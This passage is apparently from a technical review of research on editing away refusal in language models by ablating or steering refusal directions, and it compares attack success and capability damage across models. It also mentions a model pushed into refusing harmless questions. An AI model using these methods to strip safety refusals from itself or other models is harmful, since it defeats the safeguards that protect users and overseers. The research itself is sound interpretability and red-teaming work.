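Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is more entangled with general ability in Phi-4 Mini than in the other three models. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is about as large and lost almost nothing. In the earlier project on Phi-3 Mini, deleting a direction rebuilt from a few features left the MMLU score intact, so not all small Phi models are this fragile.

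The way researchers choose the direction probably matters too. Arditi and colleagues ruled out directions if editing them greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence. Siu and colleagues chose the direction with the highest attack success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Their method doesn't penalize directions that also damage the model, and Llama Guard 3 sometimes counts nonsense as a successful jailbreak. The search might therefore have missed a refusal direction in Phi-4 Mini that could be edited with less damage.

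Some of the variation also comes from what researchers measure. In Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues found no direction that met their KL divergence limit of 0.1, or even a looser limit of 0.5. The direction they used had a divergence of 1.8. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.3%. But when the researchers asked whether it had meant to give its previous answer, which it had written without interference, it said yes 17.8% of the time instead of 37.5%.

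Deleting even a random direction can change a model's behavior in ways that MMLU doesn't detect. Qwen3-14B normally claimed as its own 42.1% of the answers that an attacker had started. With a random direction deleted, it claimed 87.6%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

Harder tests may reveal more damage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) deleted refusal directions from four models that reason at length before answering. The edited models generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. A small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning. But the mathematics test, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy.

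Given these results, most feature edits have little room to improve on the dense edit's MMLU and GSM8K scores. They could still do better on open-ended behavior, which few of the studies measured, or in models like Phi-4 Mini.

### Editing only some components

Siu and colleagues avoided nearly all of the damage to Phi-4 Mini while using the same refusal direction, r. They deleted r from the outputs of individual components (single attention or feed-forward steps) before these outputs joined the residual stream, instead of deleting it from the whole stream.

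The researchers started with every component before the layer where they had computed r and repeatedly dropped the least important one. They kept 10 to 13 components in each model, or 28 to 48% of the total. Editing only these gave 88 to 101% of the attack success of deleting r from the stream at a single point, and about 90 to 96% of the effect of editing every upstream component.

This second comparison is the relevant one for side effects because the researchers compared ability after the narrow edit with ability after the edit to every component. They also restricted the narrow edit in these tests to about half of the residual stream's dimensions, which lowered attack success slightly further.

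| Change from the unedited model | MMLU, every component | MMLU, selected | GSM8K, every component | GSM8K, selected | Perplexity, every component | Perplexity, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −22.4 | −2.0 | −28.1 | −1.4 | +2.59 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

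The narrow edit did less damage in ten of the twelve comparisons, but its advantage was large only in Phi-4 Mini. In the other models, the broader edit also did little damage. The biggest difference between the two edits in those models was on GSM8K in Gemma, where the narrow edit scored 1.4 points lower, a difference of about 18 of 1,319 problems.

Most of Phi-4 Mini's losses must therefore have come from parts of the edit that weren't needed to remove refusal. The earliest layers are a plausible source, because the search left them out in all four models and any change there passes through the rest of the network. This remains a guess, since the researchers did not test the excluded layers separately.

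The advantage of Yeo's feature edit in Gemma 2 2B may likewise come partly from editing fewer layers, which a dense edit can also do.

The selected components don't contain all the refusal mechanism. When the researchers edited only the excluded components, attack success was 3.3% or less in Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. At the start of the search, leaving out any single component made almost no difference, which also suggests redundancy.

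Attention steps did the most to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, often adding to the refusal signal on harmful prompts but adding nothing to it, or reducing it, on harmless ones. Feed-forward steps tended to write along the refusal direction r on both. Editing attention outputs should therefore affect harmless prompts less, somewhat like zero-ablating an inactive feature, which changes nothing. But most of the components selected in every model were feed-forward steps, so the full edit still changes activations on harmless text.

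### Thinning the vector

The second restriction that Siu and colleagues used keeps only the largest entries of r. Let s be the share of r's squared length that these entries hold. When r has length one, the component that remains along it after the edit is

r·h′ = (1 − s)(r·h)

At s = 0.95, 5% of the refusal signal in a component's output remains. The researchers needed 51 to 54% of the dimensions to reach that level, which they take as evidence that refusal lines up with particular dimensions of the residual stream.

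However, a direction with no special structure would give much the same result. If its entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 55% would hold 95% of the squared length. The researchers tried to rule this out by repeating the test with a randomly rotated r, which removed almost no refusal. But a randomly rotated r is a random direction, and deleting one shouldn't remove refusal however many entries it has.

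*What Drives Representation Steering?* dropped far more entries by choosing them according to their estimated effect on the answer. It could remove about 85% of the vector's entries in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B before attack success fell substantially. In Llama, keeping only 9 of the 3,072 entries still gave an attack success rate of 76% on JailbreakBench, compared with 85% for the full vector.

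The thinner vectors did more damage to ordinary text, however. The table gives perplexity on the Pile, with attack success on JailbreakBench in parentheses.

| Model | Unedited | Full vector | Thinned, most of the effect left | Thinned as far as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.84 (0%) | 17.63 (80%) | 20.07 (77%) | 21.33 (25%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.99 (2%) | 15.79 (85%) | 17.85 (83%) | 20.89 (76%) |
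| Qwen3 8B | 9.45 (4%) | 11.45 (83%) | 13.17 (80%) | 16.10 (27%) |

Even the full vector raised Gemma's perplexity by 37%, while Siu's edit to every component raised it by about 2%. The two studies used different text samples, but the main reason for the difference is probably the type of edit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* adds or subtracts a fixed vector at every token, whereas directional ablation removes only as much of r as the activation contains. Arditi and colleagues also found that directional ablation disturbs a model's predictions less than adding a vector does.

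The superposition hypothesis may explain why changing fewer numbers does more damage. If concepts overlap as it describes, each entry of the residual stream contributes to many concepts, so editing a few entries can disturb all of those concepts.

Llama's nine remaining entries were also much better at removing refusal than at causing it. When the researchers added the nine-entry vector on harmless prompts, the model still answered 95.5% of them, compared with 3% when they added the full vector. Breaking the refusal mechanism evidently takes fewer entries than activating it, so removing refusal is weak evidence that an edit has isolated the mechanism.

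A thinned refusal vector can work well even if the original vector is not sparse, because an entry's effect depends on how later layers use it as well as on its size. In a model with 80 billion parameters, *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the ten largest entries of a refusal vector held only 1.9% of its total magnitude.

The connections that the vectors act through may be easier to identify than the important entries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* compared vectors obtained in three ways in Gemma and Llama. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. About 10% of the connections after the edited layer reproduced 85% of a vector's effect on the model's next-token choices. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each set also worked well for the other vectors. This supports Siu's choice to look for components, although these connections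 come after the edit, while Siu's components come before the layer where r was computed.

### Cleaning the direction

A third approach starts from a flaw in the direction itself. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) argues that the usual difference between averages mixes refusal with unrelated abilities and writing styles. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. The two-dimensional example had the same problem, except that refusal was mixed with legal vocabulary instead of reasoning skills.

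The overlap is well above chance but modest. Deleting r would remove only about 5% of an activation that lies along the logic direction and 3% of one along the coding direction, since the share removed is the square of the cosine similarity. The logic and coding directions are rough estimates, each based on only 20 to 30 prompts.

Cristofano compared a cleaned direction with the standard one in five Qwen and Ministral models. The standard edit raised perplexity on encyclopedia text by 0.05 to 1.57, and the cleaned edit by at most 0.06. Next-token KL divergence was 0.10 to 2.09 for the standard edit and 0.02 to 0.04 for the cleaned one. The cleaned edit removed refusal at least as well in four of the five models. The models refused at most 2% of harmful requests after the cleaned edit and up to 42% after the standard one.

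These are large improvements, but they may not all come from removing logic and coding from the direction. In one layer that Cristofano examined, the full set of concept directions explained only about 3.5% of the refusal direction. Removing that part would leave a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the original. The cleaned edit also had its own rule for how strongly to change the weights, and the main results do not separate the effects of that rule and of cleaning.

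The tests of mathematics and code leave a similar gap, because Cristofano reports results only for the unedited models and the cleaned edit. They therefore don't show that the standard edit harmed either ability. After the cleaned edit, perplexity on GSM8K solutions rose by at most 0.04, and perplexity on programming problems fell in all five models. The paper includes no accuracy tests, and a model can predict a written solution well without being able to solve the problem.

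### Compared with autoencoder features

Among the dense methods, Siu's edit isolates the places where refusal enters the residual stream, the thinned vectors isolate some coordinates of the refusal direction, and Cristofano's edit isolates a direction with less unrelated material in it. Unlike these edits, an SAE feature has an encoder as well as a direction, so zero ablation changes nothing where the feature is off. A dense edit leaves an activation unchanged only if the activation has no component along the deleted direction, or if the edit has a separate gate like the ones O'Brien's and Ding's groups used.

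The dense methods are easier to make permanent. Siu's and Cristofano's edits can be made directly to the weights, using variants of the matrix multiplication used in abliteration. Siu's permanent version is exactly equivalent to the run-time edit. Subtracting a fixed vector is the same as adding a bias term, which a model can store if its architecture supports one. Zero ablation of SAE features needs the encoder at run time, and further training can only approximate its effect.

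No published work tests any of the three dense methods by category of harm. Siu's group pooled harmful prompts from six collections and reported one attack success rate for each model, so their results don't show whether refusals of fraud and weapons requests depend on different components. The search could be repeated with prompts from one category at a time. Starting from a separate direction for each category may not help much, though, because the directions for crime and hate speech are nearly the same in Gemma 2 9B.

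SAE features have slightly more evidence here, mainly from Khindkar and Povarova. They removed two kinds of refusal separately, and also amplified each set of features while the model answered 50 ordinary questions. Each set caused only seven or eight refusals, but the wording differed as expected. Amplifying the features for harmful requests led the model to call learning Spanish potentially dangerous, while amplifying those for questions about the model itself led it to answer that a language model can't personally learn a language. This test also did not separate one kind of harm from another.
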